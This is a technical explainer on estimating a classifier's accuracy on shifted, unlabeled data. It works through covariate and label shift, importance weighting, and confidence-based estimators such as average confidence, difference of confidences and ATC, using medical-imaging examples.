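# Estimating a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels

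## What is estimated, and from which data

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a tissue sample, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually report its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, on labeled examples held out of training. This accuracy carries over to new inputs only when they come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, and in deployment they often do not. Developers could measure accuracy on the new inputs directly if they had correct labels, but labels tend to arrive late or cost too much. Accuracy estimation without labels means estimating the classifier's accuracy from the new inputs themselves, either once, before deciding whether to deploy it, or repeatedly, to monitor it.

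In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a network to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumor. The network was right on 93.2% of held-out patches from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but on only 70.3% of patches from a hospital absent from the training data. Both figures are averages over training runs that varied by five or six points. Differences in how hospitals stain their slides probably explain much of the gap. Koh and colleagues could measure the gap because they had labels for the new hospital's slides. A hospital trying out such a system would have its own slides and the reported accuracy of 93.2%, but no diagnoses yet, so it would need to estimate the lower accuracy without labels.

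The situation is common in medicine. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a diagnostic model trained on patients in Beijing and Shanghai that hospitals in Guangzhou are considering. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of magnetic resonance imaging, where a local hospital may follow a different scanning protocol and have no expert annotations for checking a model.

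### Source, target and what the estimator may use

The source distribution, P(x, y), is the distribution of the labeled training and validation data, where x is an input and y its correct label. The target distribution, Q(x, y), is the distribution of the deployment data, for which only the inputs x are available. Many papers call the source "in-distribution" (ID) and the target "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Target accuracy is the share of target inputs that a fixed model classifies correctly.

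In practice, the estimator is given one finite batch of target inputs. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines the quantity to estimate as accuracy on that batch. This differs little from long-run accuracy when the batch is large. If long-run accuracy is 70%, the accuracy of a 1,000-input batch has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. For 68 inputs, the size of some test sets in this literature, the standard deviation is more than 5 points.

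Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, list what an estimator may use:

- the model itself, which stays fixed, since the aim is to measure it and not to improve it
- labeled source data held out from training
- unlabeled target inputs

Using held-out data matters because a network fits its training examples unusually well, so its accuracy and confidence on them would be too high.

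Methods based on disagreement also need at least two models, which doubles the computation needed for training. Others need labeled data from other shifts. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes the usual procedure: summarize in a few numbers how much each of several labeled datasets differs from the source data, pair each summary with the model's true accuracy on that dataset, fit a regression, and apply it to the new unlabeled data. Chen and colleagues object that labeled data from many distributions is expensive or impractical to collect, and that the regression may not hold under an unfamiliar shift. The least demanding methods use only the model's outputs on the target data. Yu and colleagues consider these more convenient but typically less accurate than methods that also use the training data.

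### Confidence, calibration and agreement

A neural network classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2 for "tumor" and 0 for "normal" become softmax outputs of 0.88 and 0.12. The network predicts "tumor", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to the predicted class, is 0.88.

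Predictions made with confidence 0.88 are not necessarily right 88% of the time. A model is calibrated if predictions made with confidence p are correct a fraction p of the time. For example, if a calibrated model classifies 1,000 patches with confidence 0.88, about 880 are right. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, and the common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number T before applying the softmax. With T = 2, the logits above change from 2 and 0 to 1 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73, while the predicted class stays the same. Li and colleagues describe choosing T so that average confidence on labeled source data is as close as possible to accuracy on that data.

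If a model were calibrated on the target data, its average confidence would approximate its accuracy there. But Chen and colleagues point out that networks are often badly calibrated under distribution shift. Checking calibration directly on the target data would also require the missing labels.

The agreement rate of two models is the share of inputs on which they predict the same class. If two tumor classifiers predict the same class on 870 of 1,000 patches, their agreement rate is 87% and their disagreement rate is 13%. The agreement rate is useful because it can be computed without labels, but two models can agree on a wrong answer.

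### Covariate shift and label shift

Most theory in this area concerns two idealized kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given an input does not, so Q(x) differs from P(x) while Q(y | x) = P(y | x). For example, a clinic might start to see more elderly patients, yet an X-ray of a given appearance is as likely as before to show pneumonia. Under label shift, class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, so Q(y) differs from P(y) while Q(x | y) = P(x | y). *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a second hospital that sees the same diseases at different prevalences.

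Real shifts rarely change only one thing. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, compared chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. This difference resembles label shift, but the images also differed, since most of Mount Sinai's came from portable scanners used on inpatients. The label had a different meaning too, because Mount Sinai's X-rays counted as positive even when a radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), estimation methods commonly assume that the probability of a label given an input stays fixed, and researchers have mostly studied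 them under strong assumptions like this.

Accuracy can be misleading when classes are uneven, as they are in the same X-rays. A model that always answered "no pneumonia" would be right on 98.8% of the NIH images but would miss every case. For uneven classes, Li and colleagues therefore also estimate other quantities, such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model detects. Most methods, however, estimate plain accuracy.

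### Changed inputs, lower accuracy and wrong predictions

Three questions about a deployed model are easy to confuse: whether its inputs have changed, whether its accuracy has fallen, and which of its predictions are wrong. Drift detection addresses the first by comparing source inputs with target inputs. Inputs can change a great deal without affecting accuracy, so a detected change does not by itself show that accuracy has dropped.

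Koh and colleagues trained classifiers on driving images to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, appear in each picture. A model trained on images from New York scored 87.9% on held-out New York images and 86.9% on images from California. Another model, trained on a roughly even mix of daytime and non-daytime images, scored 87.1% on that mix and 89.7% on a test set with no daytime images. Average brightness would be enough to detect the second shift, but an alarm based on it would wrongly suggest that the model's accuracy had fallen. Other researchers had found worse results outside daytime when the task was to locate objects precisely. Koh and colleagues suggest that spotting tail lights in the dark is easier than drawing an accurate box around the car. How much a shift harms accuracy depends on the task as well as the inputs, so comparing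 inputs alone cannot show whether accuracy has fallen.

In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, images from two outside sources clearly differed from the training images, but the model's performance clearly fell on only one of them. A network trained to identify where an X-ray came from was right on more than 99.9% of those from the NIH and from Mount Sinai, and on 95.6% of those from a group of Indiana hospitals. The study then tested a pneumonia model trained at the NIH, using the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without (the "AUC", where 0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.750 at the NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. In Indiana it was 0.725, which was statistically indistinguishable from the NIH result, but the Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the test could have missed a real loss.

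Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. If a hospital adopted a stricter rule for what counts as pneumonia, some X-rays would be labeled differently, and the model's accuracy would change without any change in the images. Every estimator therefore relies on some assumption about the shift. Garg and colleagues prove that without one, no method can work for all shifts.

Error detection, which means finding the individual wrong predictions, is harder than estimating accuracy. A good error detector also provides an accuracy estimate, which is the share of inputs it leaves unflagged. But a poor detector can also give an accurate estimate. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and a detector flags 300 inputs, of which only 150 are real errors. The 150 false alarms offset the 150 missed errors, so the accuracy estimate is exactly right at 70%. If the inputs were medical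 scans, a doctor who reread the flagged ones would still spend half of that effort on scans the model had classified correctly.

### Measures of success

The standard score for an estimator is its mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy over a set of shifts. Many papers also report the correlation between estimated and true accuracy, which is 1 when the two lie exactly on a rising straight line. Coverage also matters when an optimistic estimate is dangerous. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) defines coverage as the share of shifts on which the true error does not exceed the stated error.

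These scores can point in different directions. Take four target sets on which a model's true accuracies are 80, 70, 60 and 50%, and three invented estimators:

| Estimated accuracies (%) | Correlation | MAE (points) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 80, 70 | 1.00 | 20 | 0% |
| 78, 73, 57, 52 | 0.97 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 60, 50, 40, 30 | 1.00 | 20 | 100% |

The estimates in the top row correlate perfectly with true accuracy but are always 20 points too high. Correlation is unaffected by adding a constant to the estimates or by stretching or squeezing their scale. This doesn't matter for ranking hospitals by how badly a model does there, but it does matter for deciding whether the model meets a minimum of 75% at one particular hospital. Fitting a line through past estimates and true accuracies would remove the offset, but this requires labeled data from other shifts, and the line has to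 hold for the new shift too. Garg and colleagues found that for several earlier methods, the fitted line was far from the line where estimated and true accuracy are equal.

MAE can hide large individual errors. If ten estimates are off by 2 points and one is off by 40, the MAE is only 5.5 points. MAE also doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. Rosenfeld and Garg tested average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy as the share of target inputs whose confidence score is above a threshold fitted on source data. Its MAE was 6.7 points, among the lowest of the existing methods they compared, but its coverage was only 30%.[^1] An estimator that erred equally often in each direction would have about 50% coverage, so ATC tended to overestimate accuracy. High coverage alone doesn't show that an estimator is useful, because always estimating 0% accuracy gives 100%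 coverage.

[^1]: These figures leave out models whose training forced source and target data to look alike internally, which Rosenfeld and Garg report separately.

### The recurring test sets

Researchers compare estimators on a small number of public test sets. All of them include labels for the target data, but researchers use these labels only to score the estimates. The descriptions below follow Koh and colleagues for the three WILDS datasets, *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) for CIFAR-10-C, and Garg and colleagues and Yu and colleagues for the rest.

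| Test set | Source data | Target data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 types of artificial corruption, such as noise |
| CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10 | New photographs from a repeat of the original collection process |
| ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | New photographs from a repeat of the original collection process |
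| FMoW (WILDS) | Satellite images from before 2013, in 62 building and land-use classes | Images from 2016 onwards |
| Camelyon17 (WILDS) | Tissue patches from several hospitals, with or without tumor | Patches from a different hospital |
| iWildCam (WILDS) | Photographs of 182 animal species from automatic cameras in the wild | Photographs from other cameras |
| BREEDS | ImageNet classes merged into broader ones | The same broad classes, made up of subclasses absent from training |

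Good results on one kind of shift may not transfer to another. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that models robust to artificial corruption can still fail on shifts between real datasets, and there is no obvious reason to expect estimators to be different. They also chose the WILDS datasets because performance drops under those shifts, and left out the driving images because they found no drop there. An estimator that always predicted a drop would therefore score misleadingly well on WILDS, so a good score there is weak evidence that an estimator avoids predicting drops that don't occur.

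## Which assumptions make accuracy knowable without labels

Unlabeled target inputs show how often each kind of input occurs, but not which labels those inputs have. The inputs alone therefore don't determine the model's accuracy, even in a tiny example.

### Two explanations of the same inputs

Suppose every scan is of type a (clear) or type b (with a shadow). Healthy patients (class 0) have a clear scan 90% of the time, and ill patients (class 1) 40% of the time. The two classes are equally common in the source data. A model that predicts 0 on a and 1 on b is right on 90% of class 0 and 60% of class 1, so its source accuracy is 75%, the highest any rule can reach on this source.

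Clear scans make up 65% of the source. In the target, a and b are equally common. Under label shift, each class still produces clear scans at its old rate, so the share of clear scans can only have fallen because class 1 has become more common, from 50% to 80%. Under covariate shift, a clear scan is as likely as before to come from a healthy patient (0.45/0.65, or 69%), and a scan with a shadow is as likely as before to come from an ill one (0.30/0.35, or 86%). Per 1,000 target scans, this gives:

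| Scan and true class | Model is | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, class 0 | right | 180 | 346 |
| a, class 1 | wrong | 320 | 154 |
| b, class 0 | wrong | 20 | 71 |
| b, class 1 | right | 480 | 429 |
| Accuracy | | 66% | 77.5% |

Both columns contain 500 clear scans and 500 with a shadow, so more unlabeled scans would not help us choose between them. Without any assumption, accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%, because every clear scan might now come from an ill patient and every scan with a shadow from a healthy one.

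### The general result

Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Proposition 1. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. Suppose we know the full source distribution P(x, y) and the target input distribution Q(x). Then the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if these distributions and the assumptions about the shift together allow only one Q(y | x).

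One direction is easy. If only one Q(y | x) is possible, target accuracy is the average, over target inputs, of the probability that the label equals the model's prediction, and every term in that average is known. The proof of the other direction uses two classes:

1. Suppose two different label distributions, Q(y | x) and Q′(y | x), both fit everything that is known, and they differ on some inputs that occur in the target.
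2. Build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever Q makes class 1 more probable than Q′ does, and 1 wherever Q makes it less probable. Elsewhere it may predict anything.
3. On every input where Q and Q′ differ, this classifier is wrong more often under Q. On all other inputs it is wrong equally often under both.
4. Its accuracy is therefore lower under Q than under Q′, although the available data are the same.

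Therefore, no estimator works for every shift. An estimator returns one accuracy for a given set of unlabeled data, but the true accuracy may differ depending on the type of shift. An estimate of 66% for the scans is right under label shift and 11.5 points too low under covariate shift.

### Covariate shift: weighting by inputs

Under covariate shift, labeled source examples remain valid and only their proportions are wrong. Importance weighting corrects the proportions. Target accuracy is the sum of Q(x, y) over all pairs of input and label on which the model is right. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x, y) turns the sum into an average over source data in which each example has the weight Q(x, y)/P(x, y). Since Q(y | x) = P(y | x), the label part cancels, which leaves

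w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

For the scans, the weight is 0.50/0.65 = 0.77 for a and 0.50/0.35 = 1.43 for b. Correctly classified clear scans are 45% of the source and correctly classified shadows are 30%, so the estimated accuracy is 0.45 × 0.77 + 0.30 × 1.43, or 77.5%.

For photographs or text, nobody knows P(x) or Q(x), so the ratio has to be estimated. A common way, explained in *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021), is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Suppose the two samples are the same size and this classifier gives an input a 0.8 probability of coming from the target. That input is then four times as common in the target as in the source, so it gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

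Importance weighting needs overlap, meaning that every input that occurs in the target must have some chance of occurring in the source. Otherwise no labeled example can represent it. A feature irrelevant to the task can eliminate this overlap. In an example by Chen, Goel and colleagues, an irrelevant number always lies between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target. Every source example then gets a weight of zero, so the estimated accuracy is zero regardless of the true accuracy. Medical images can come close to this, since the network that could tell NIH X-rays from Mount Sinai ones would assign almost every source X-ray a weight near zero.

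Partial overlap is a milder problem. It gives a few examples very large weights. Suppose one kind of input makes up 1% of the source and half of the target. Each such input gets a weight of 50, and 1,000 labeled source examples include only about ten of them, which determine half of the estimate. If the model is right on 70% of such inputs, its accuracy on ten of them has a standard deviation of 14 points, which by itself gives the final estimate a standard deviation of about 7 points. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate vary less but adds no information about these inputs.

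### Label shift: weighting by classes

Under label shift, the model's accuracy within each class carries over, and only the new class frequencies are missing. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, recover them from the model's own predictions, a correction that epidemiologists had already used in the 1960s. They start from the confusion matrix, a table of how often each predicted class occurs together with each true class in held-out source data. For the scans, let q be the unknown target share of class 1. The model predicts 0 on 90% of class 0 and 40% of class 1, and on half of the target overall, so

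0.9(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.5,

which gives q = 0.8. The class weights Q(y)/P(y) are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for class 0 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for class 1, and the estimated accuracy is 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 1.6, or 66%. With k classes there are k such equations, and inverting the confusion matrix solves them.

The model may be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but two conditions must hold besides label shift. The source must contain every class that occurs in the target, and the matrix must be invertible, so the model can't respond to two classes in exactly the same way. If the matrix is nearly singular, small errors in the observed shares become large errors in q. For example, if ill patients had clear scans 85% of the time instead of 40%, a one-point error in the observed share of clear scans would become a 20-point error in q. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that also grows as the classes become harder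 to tell apart.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares the confusion-matrix method with maximum likelihood, which chooses the class weights that make the observed target inputs most probable. Maximum likelihood uses the model's full probabilities, whereas the confusion matrix reduces each prediction to a class or an average and so loses information. In the paper's experiments, maximum likelihood had a mean squared error two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift. This advantage depends on calibration, since earlier work had found that maximum likelihood did worse than the confusion matrix when the network was uncalibrated. Zhang's method is meant to need less calibration. It takes the class mix among the most confident predictions as a first estimate, then works through the less confident ones in order, updating the estimate after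 each. It did better than maximum likelihood on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

Lipton and colleagues recommend assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. During an epidemic, a larger share of people with a cough have pneumonia, so the probability of the label given the input changes and the covariate shift assumption fails. Pneumonia may still look the same as before, as label shift assumes. Unlabeled data can sometimes rule out label shift. If only 30% of target scans were clear, no mix of the two classes could explain it, because even ill patients have clear scans 40% of the time. Unlabeled data can't rule out covariate shift in this way, because covariate shift allows any mix of clear scans and scans with shadows.

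### Letting the user name what has changed

*Mandoline* keeps importance weighting but applies it to a few properties the user expects to matter. The user writes yes-or-no functions, called slices, such as "the image is blurry" or "the sentence contains *not*". The method then weights each source example by how much more common its combination of slices is in the target than in the source. This is far easier than comparing whole images, and differences that no slice describes cannot inflate the weights. The method assumes that the slices capture every change that affects accuracy.

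Chen, Goel and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces, blurring 30% of the target images and 1% of the source images. A network that classified the faces as male or female was right on 97.5% of sharp images and 91% of blurry ones. Reweighting these accuracies by the target proportions gives 0.7 × 97.5 + 0.3 × 91, or about 95.6%, which matched the true target accuracy. Over repeated runs, the average error of this estimate was 0.16 points, compared with 0.53 for weights from a source-versus-target classifier and 1.74 for using the source accuracy unchanged. The images were sliced by blur, the same property the experimenters had changed, so this was a best case for the method. On online comments, where they varied how often eight identity groups appeared, the source-versus-target classifier did better, with an error of 0.03 points against 0.12 for reweighting by slice.

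The slices were less obvious for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where the source sentences came from a single genre and the target sentences from many. Chen, Goel and colleagues used the model's predicted class and how uncertain it was as slices. Their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.6 points across eight models, compared with 5.5 for the best alternative and 6.2 for the unadjusted source accuracy. With these slices, the assumption became that predictions made with a given uncertainty are right as often in the target as in the source, which is close to assuming that calibration carries over.

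Another target set, HANS, contains only sentence pairs that share most of their words. Models often wrongly assume that one sentence follows from the other when they share words. With one slice for shared words, the accuracy estimate was off by 16.9 points. Three more slices reduced the error to 5.9 points, and a slice built from a source-versus-target classifier reduced it to 0.6. But the experimenters had moved 1% of HANS, with labels, into the source data, because the original source had almost no pairs with shared words where the second sentence did not follow. A user without target labels would have had very few such pairs to reweight.

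### Shifts in the label and a few features

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) allows the classes and a few features to change together, and the user need not say which features. Under this assumption, called sparse joint shift, the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and the shifted features, stays the same. In effect, label shift holds within each group defined by the shifted features. If age is the shifted feature, the old and the young may each have a new rate of illness, but ill people of a given age show the same symptoms as before. One can then estimate the new rate in each age group from the symptoms, much as one could estimate q from the scans.

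This works only if the remaining features distinguish the classes within every group. The shift must also be sparse, because the proof of identifiability fails once more than half of the features may change. Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, shows that a shift that is sparse for one set of features is also sparse for every larger set that contains it. If the set includes all features, every shift qualifies, so the assumption rules nothing out. Tasche also finds inconsistencies in SEES, the algorithms proposed for estimating the weights, that could keep them from finding the best solution.

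Even so, SEES did well where its assumption held. In data on COVID-19 tests, Chen, Zaharia and Zou started from a 40% positive rate in both age groups and raised it to 80% among the old and 50% among the young. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 points. SEES estimated a change of 16.7 points, a label-shift method 26.3, and a covariate-shift method 1.6. They also tested natural shifts between American states and between years on three tabular datasets. The version of SEES for continuous features had a root-mean-square error of 1.7 to 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the label-shift method and 3.4 to 5.2 for the covariate-shift method. The version for discrete features did slightly worse than the label-shift method on one of the three datasets, the insurance data.

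### Changing the source data as little as possible

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (EPA), by Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), reweights the source data without estimating the full ratio Q(x)/P(x). Among the weights that make the source data match the target on chosen statistics, it uses those closest to uniform in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This avoids the extreme weights that make ordinary importance weighting unstable. The weight of source example x is proportional to exp(ξ · Φ(x)), where Φ(x) lists the statistics and ξ holds one coefficient for each. Finding ξ is a convex problem with a single solution. In the experiments, Φ recorded which of ten bins each feature and the model's output fell into.

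Amoukou and colleagues tested EPA on tabular data with boosted decision trees. They measured a model's error as the average gap between its predicted probability and the true label. The figures below concern this error rather than accuracy, and are in points on a scale of 0 to 100. Each row covers shifts that raised the model's true error by the amount shown.

| Shift | Rise in true error | EPA | SEES (continuous) | Source-versus-target classifier |
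|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 11–21 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| One feature and the labels | 27–34 | 6.4 | 22.2 | 24.9 |
| Census data, other states and years | 24–34 | 5.5 | 18.6 | 16.7 |

EPA's lead was smaller on milder shifts, and in a few groups SEES was slightly ahead.

EPA is presented as not assuming a particular kind of shift. Its guarantee assumes that some single model does well on both source and target. But EPA's weights depend only on the inputs, so the mix of labels for each input stays as it was in the source. For the two kinds of scan, it would estimate the accuracy at 77.5%, the covariate-shift answer, even if label shift had occurred and the true accuracy were 66%. This would not violate the guarantee, which allows an error as large as the best single model's error on the reweighted source plus that model's error on the target, here 22.5 + 34 = 56.5 points. The guarantee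 is therefore informative only where the inputs nearly determine the labels and the rule connecting them holds in both source and target.

### When source labels are also missing

All these methods assume the source labels are a fair sample, but in medicine they often are not. A hospital knows a blood value only for patients whose doctor ordered the test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, address this problem together with covariate shift. They weight each labeled patient by Q(x)/P(x), as before, divided by the probability that a patient like this was tested. If a type of patient is twice as common in the target as in the source, and doctors tested one in ten of them in the source, each tested patient of that type counts 20 times.

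Such products can become very large, so Ulichney and Coston use the weights only for a correction. Their estimator fits a second model on tested source patients, uses it to predict the original model's loss on each target patient, and averages these predictions. It then adds the weighted average of the second model's errors on tested patients. The remaining bias depends on products of the errors in the fitted parts, so it is small when each part is moderately accurate.

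The method needs overlap, and every type of patient must have had some chance of a test. It also assumes covariate shift, and that whether a patient was tested depends only on recorded features. Neither of these last two assumptions can be checked directly with data of this kind. In an experiment that combined patient records from American intensive care units with simulated outcomes and testing, the estimator had the least bias in all three hospitals that differed from the source. Methods that corrected for only the shift or only the selective testing could be far from the true loss. With real laboratory results, the true loss was unknown, so that comparison shows only that the methods disagree. In further simulations, every estimator became more biased as an unrecorded factor had more influence on both testing and outcomes.

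### Do the theorems matter for trained networks?

Proposition 1 concerns arbitrary classifiers, and its proof constructs one that fails exactly where two explanations differ. Nobody deploys such a classifier, so one might object that the result has little bearing on trained networks on natural data.

A particular model's accuracy is a single number, and it can be identifiable even when the labels are not. If ill patients instead have a shadow 90% of the time, the model is right on 90% of each class and on 90% of each type of scan, so its accuracy is 90% under both label shift and covariate shift. Garg and colleagues overlook such cases in an illustration where the two classes follow overlapping bell curves. They state that the two assumptions imply different errors for every classifier, but their derivation contains a sign error. If the source classes are equally common, the classifier that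 divides the curves at their midpoint has the same error under both assumptions. The proposition does not depend on this illustration.

The ambiguity also shrinks when inputs nearly determine labels. Suppose 99% of healthy patients and 2% of ill patients have clear scans, and illness again rises from 50% to 80%. Accuracy is 98.2% under label shift, and the same inputs would imply 98.8% under covariate shift. Photographs of everyday objects are probably closer to this case than to the original example, which may help explain why estimators with no stated assumption often do well on them.

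The corollary still holds despite this objection. The model in the original example was the best possible one for its source, not a contrived one, and either shift could plausibly happen in a hospital. In an even simpler case, the rule for what counts as pneumonia becomes stricter, and an estimator that uses only the network's inputs and outputs would keep returning the old accuracy.

Estimators that don't specify a kind of shift still depend on which kind occurs. ATC assumes a confidence threshold fitted on source data still works on the target, some disagreement methods assume classifiers err independently, and bounds that use a critic assume it disagrees with the model at least as much as the true labels do. Good results on past shifts are evidence that such an assumption often holds, but they do not show that it will hold for the next shift. In tests by Garg and colleagues, ATC's accuracy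 estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points on newly collected versions of ImageNet, but by 18 points on the unseen subclasses of one BREEDS dataset, where importance weighting based on the model's confidence was off by 32 points.

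## Confidence scores as an estimate of accuracy

A model's confidence often falls when a shift makes it less accurate. The estimators in this section turn such a fall into an accuracy estimate, and they differ in what they assume about the confidences. A small invented example makes them easy to compare. It has ten labeled source inputs, of which the model classifies eight correctly, and ten unlabeled target inputs:

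| | Confidences | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.823 | 80% |
| Target | 0.98, 0.94, 0.90, 0.83, 0.75, 0.68, 0.62, 0.58, 0.52, 0.45 | 0.725 | unknown |

The lowest confidence is 0.45, so there must be at least three classes. With two, the predicted class would always get at least 0.5.

### Average confidence

Let f_j(x) be the probability that the model assigns to class j. Average confidence (AC) estimates target accuracy as

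average of max_j f_j(x) over the target inputs,

which is 72.5% in the example. This is right if the model is calibrated on the target, but a weaker condition is enough, since overconfidence on some predictions can offset underconfidence on others.

Calibrated confidences also show how much the accuracy of one batch may differ from the estimate by chance. Each prediction is like a coin toss with its own probability of success, so the number of correct predictions follows a Poisson binomial distribution. For the ten target inputs, the standard deviation of accuracy is 13 percentage points. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) derives valid confidence intervals for AC. In the paper's tests of binary classifiers on synthetic data under covariate shift, AC beat more complex estimators in many cases, but the ranking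 depended heavily on the case.

For neural networks, average confidence (AC) usually overestimates accuracy. Garg and colleagues found that its average error on the FMoW satellite images was 33.5 percentage points. Temperature scaling on source data reduced the error to 12.8 points, which is still too large for most purposes.

### Why calibration on the source can fail on the target

Calibration holds on average over a population, so a change in the mix of patients can break it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 source patients a 0.9 probability of being ill, and 800 of them are young and 200 are old. If 95% of the young patients and 70% of the old ones are ill, then 760 + 140 = 900 are ill, and the model is perfectly calibrated at 0.9. Now suppose that 1,000 target patients also receive a 0.9, but 200 are young and 800 are old. At the same rates of illness, 190 + 560 = 750 are ill, so the model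 is right only 75% of the time while still outputting 0.9.

This is covariate shift, because patients of each age are as likely to be ill as before. The calibration fails because the score of 0.9 covers two age groups that were never equally predictable, and the shift changes their proportions. A model calibrated within each age group, with scores of 0.95 and 0.70, would have stayed calibrated. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a model stays calibrated under covariate shift if it is calibrated within a rich enough collection of groups. With many features, there are too many possible groups to check.

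A network's confidence can also be unreliable on inputs unlike anything in the source, because no source label constrains it there. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) cites a large study in which calibration methods seldom worked well under distribution shift. The same problem arises when a deployed system's inputs change over time. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), on monitoring safety classifiers, applies AC to one predicted class at a time. Its guarantee holds only if the confidence scores are calibrated on current traffic, which a correction fitted on earlier labeled data may not ensure.

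### Difference of confidences

Guillory and colleagues proposed a simple correction. In the example, average source confidence is 82.3% and source accuracy is 80%, so the model is overconfident by 2.3 points on the source. Difference of confidences (DoC) assumes that it is overconfident by the same amount on the target:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence).

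This gives 80 − (82.3 − 72.5) = 70.2%, which is the AC estimate minus the 2.3 points. If the model's average confidence on the source already equals its accuracy there, DoC and AC give the same estimate. Garg and colleagues print the formula with the sign of the confidence difference reversed, so a fall in confidence would raise the estimated accuracy, here to 89.8%. This seems to be a misprint, since their DoC and AC results are close once the model is calibrated, as the correct sign implies. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) gives the correct sign.

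The correction helps a lot when the model was already overconfident before the shift. On FMoW, without temperature scaling, it cut the average error from 33.5 to 5.9 points in tests by Garg and colleagues. On CIFAR-10-C, the error fell only from 16.5 to 13.9 points. Most of the overconfidence there must have appeared with the corruptions, so a constant fitted on clean photographs could not have removed it.

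Guillory and colleagues also used DoC, the drop in average confidence, as the input to a regression that predicts the drop in accuracy. They fitted the regression on labeled images with artificial corruptions, then applied it to natural shifts such as drawings and video frames. This reduced the prediction error by 46% compared with the other methods they tried. The regression can predict, for example, a two-point drop in accuracy for each one-point drop in confidence, but fitting it requires labeled data from other shifts. Some of the natural test sets contain only some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For these, they computed confidence over the shared classes alone, which requires knowing which classes the target contains.

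### Average thresholded confidence

ATC, the estimator that Garg and colleagues proposed, does not interpret confidences as probabilities at all. It has two steps:

1. On labeled source data, choose a threshold t so that the share of inputs with a score below t equals the model's error rate.
2. Estimate the target error as the share of target inputs with a score below t.

In the example, the source error is 20%, and a threshold of 0.65 leaves two of the ten source confidences below it. Four of the ten target confidences are below 0.65, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. Any threshold between 0.60 and 0.70 would fit the source equally well, but the estimate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. With thousands of source examples, this ambiguity nearly disappears.

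The score can be the confidence, as here, or the negative entropy, Σ_j f_j(x) log f_j(x), which uses all the probabilities. Suppose the model assigns three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for one input, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another. The confidence is 0.6 for both, but the negative entropy is −0.67 for the first input and −0.95 for the second, because the second splits the remaining probability between two classes. With only two classes, both scores rank the inputs in the same order and lead to the same estimate.

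Only this order matters to ATC. Squaring every confidence in the example keeps the order but ruins any calibration:

| Estimator | Original confidences | Squared confidences |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 72.5% | 55.6% |
| Difference of confidences | 70.2% | 65.7% |
| ATC | 60% | 60% |

For the same reason, temperature scaling makes no difference to ATC in two-class problems. With more classes it can change the order of the inputs, and Garg and colleagues found that it usually made ATC somewhat more accurate.

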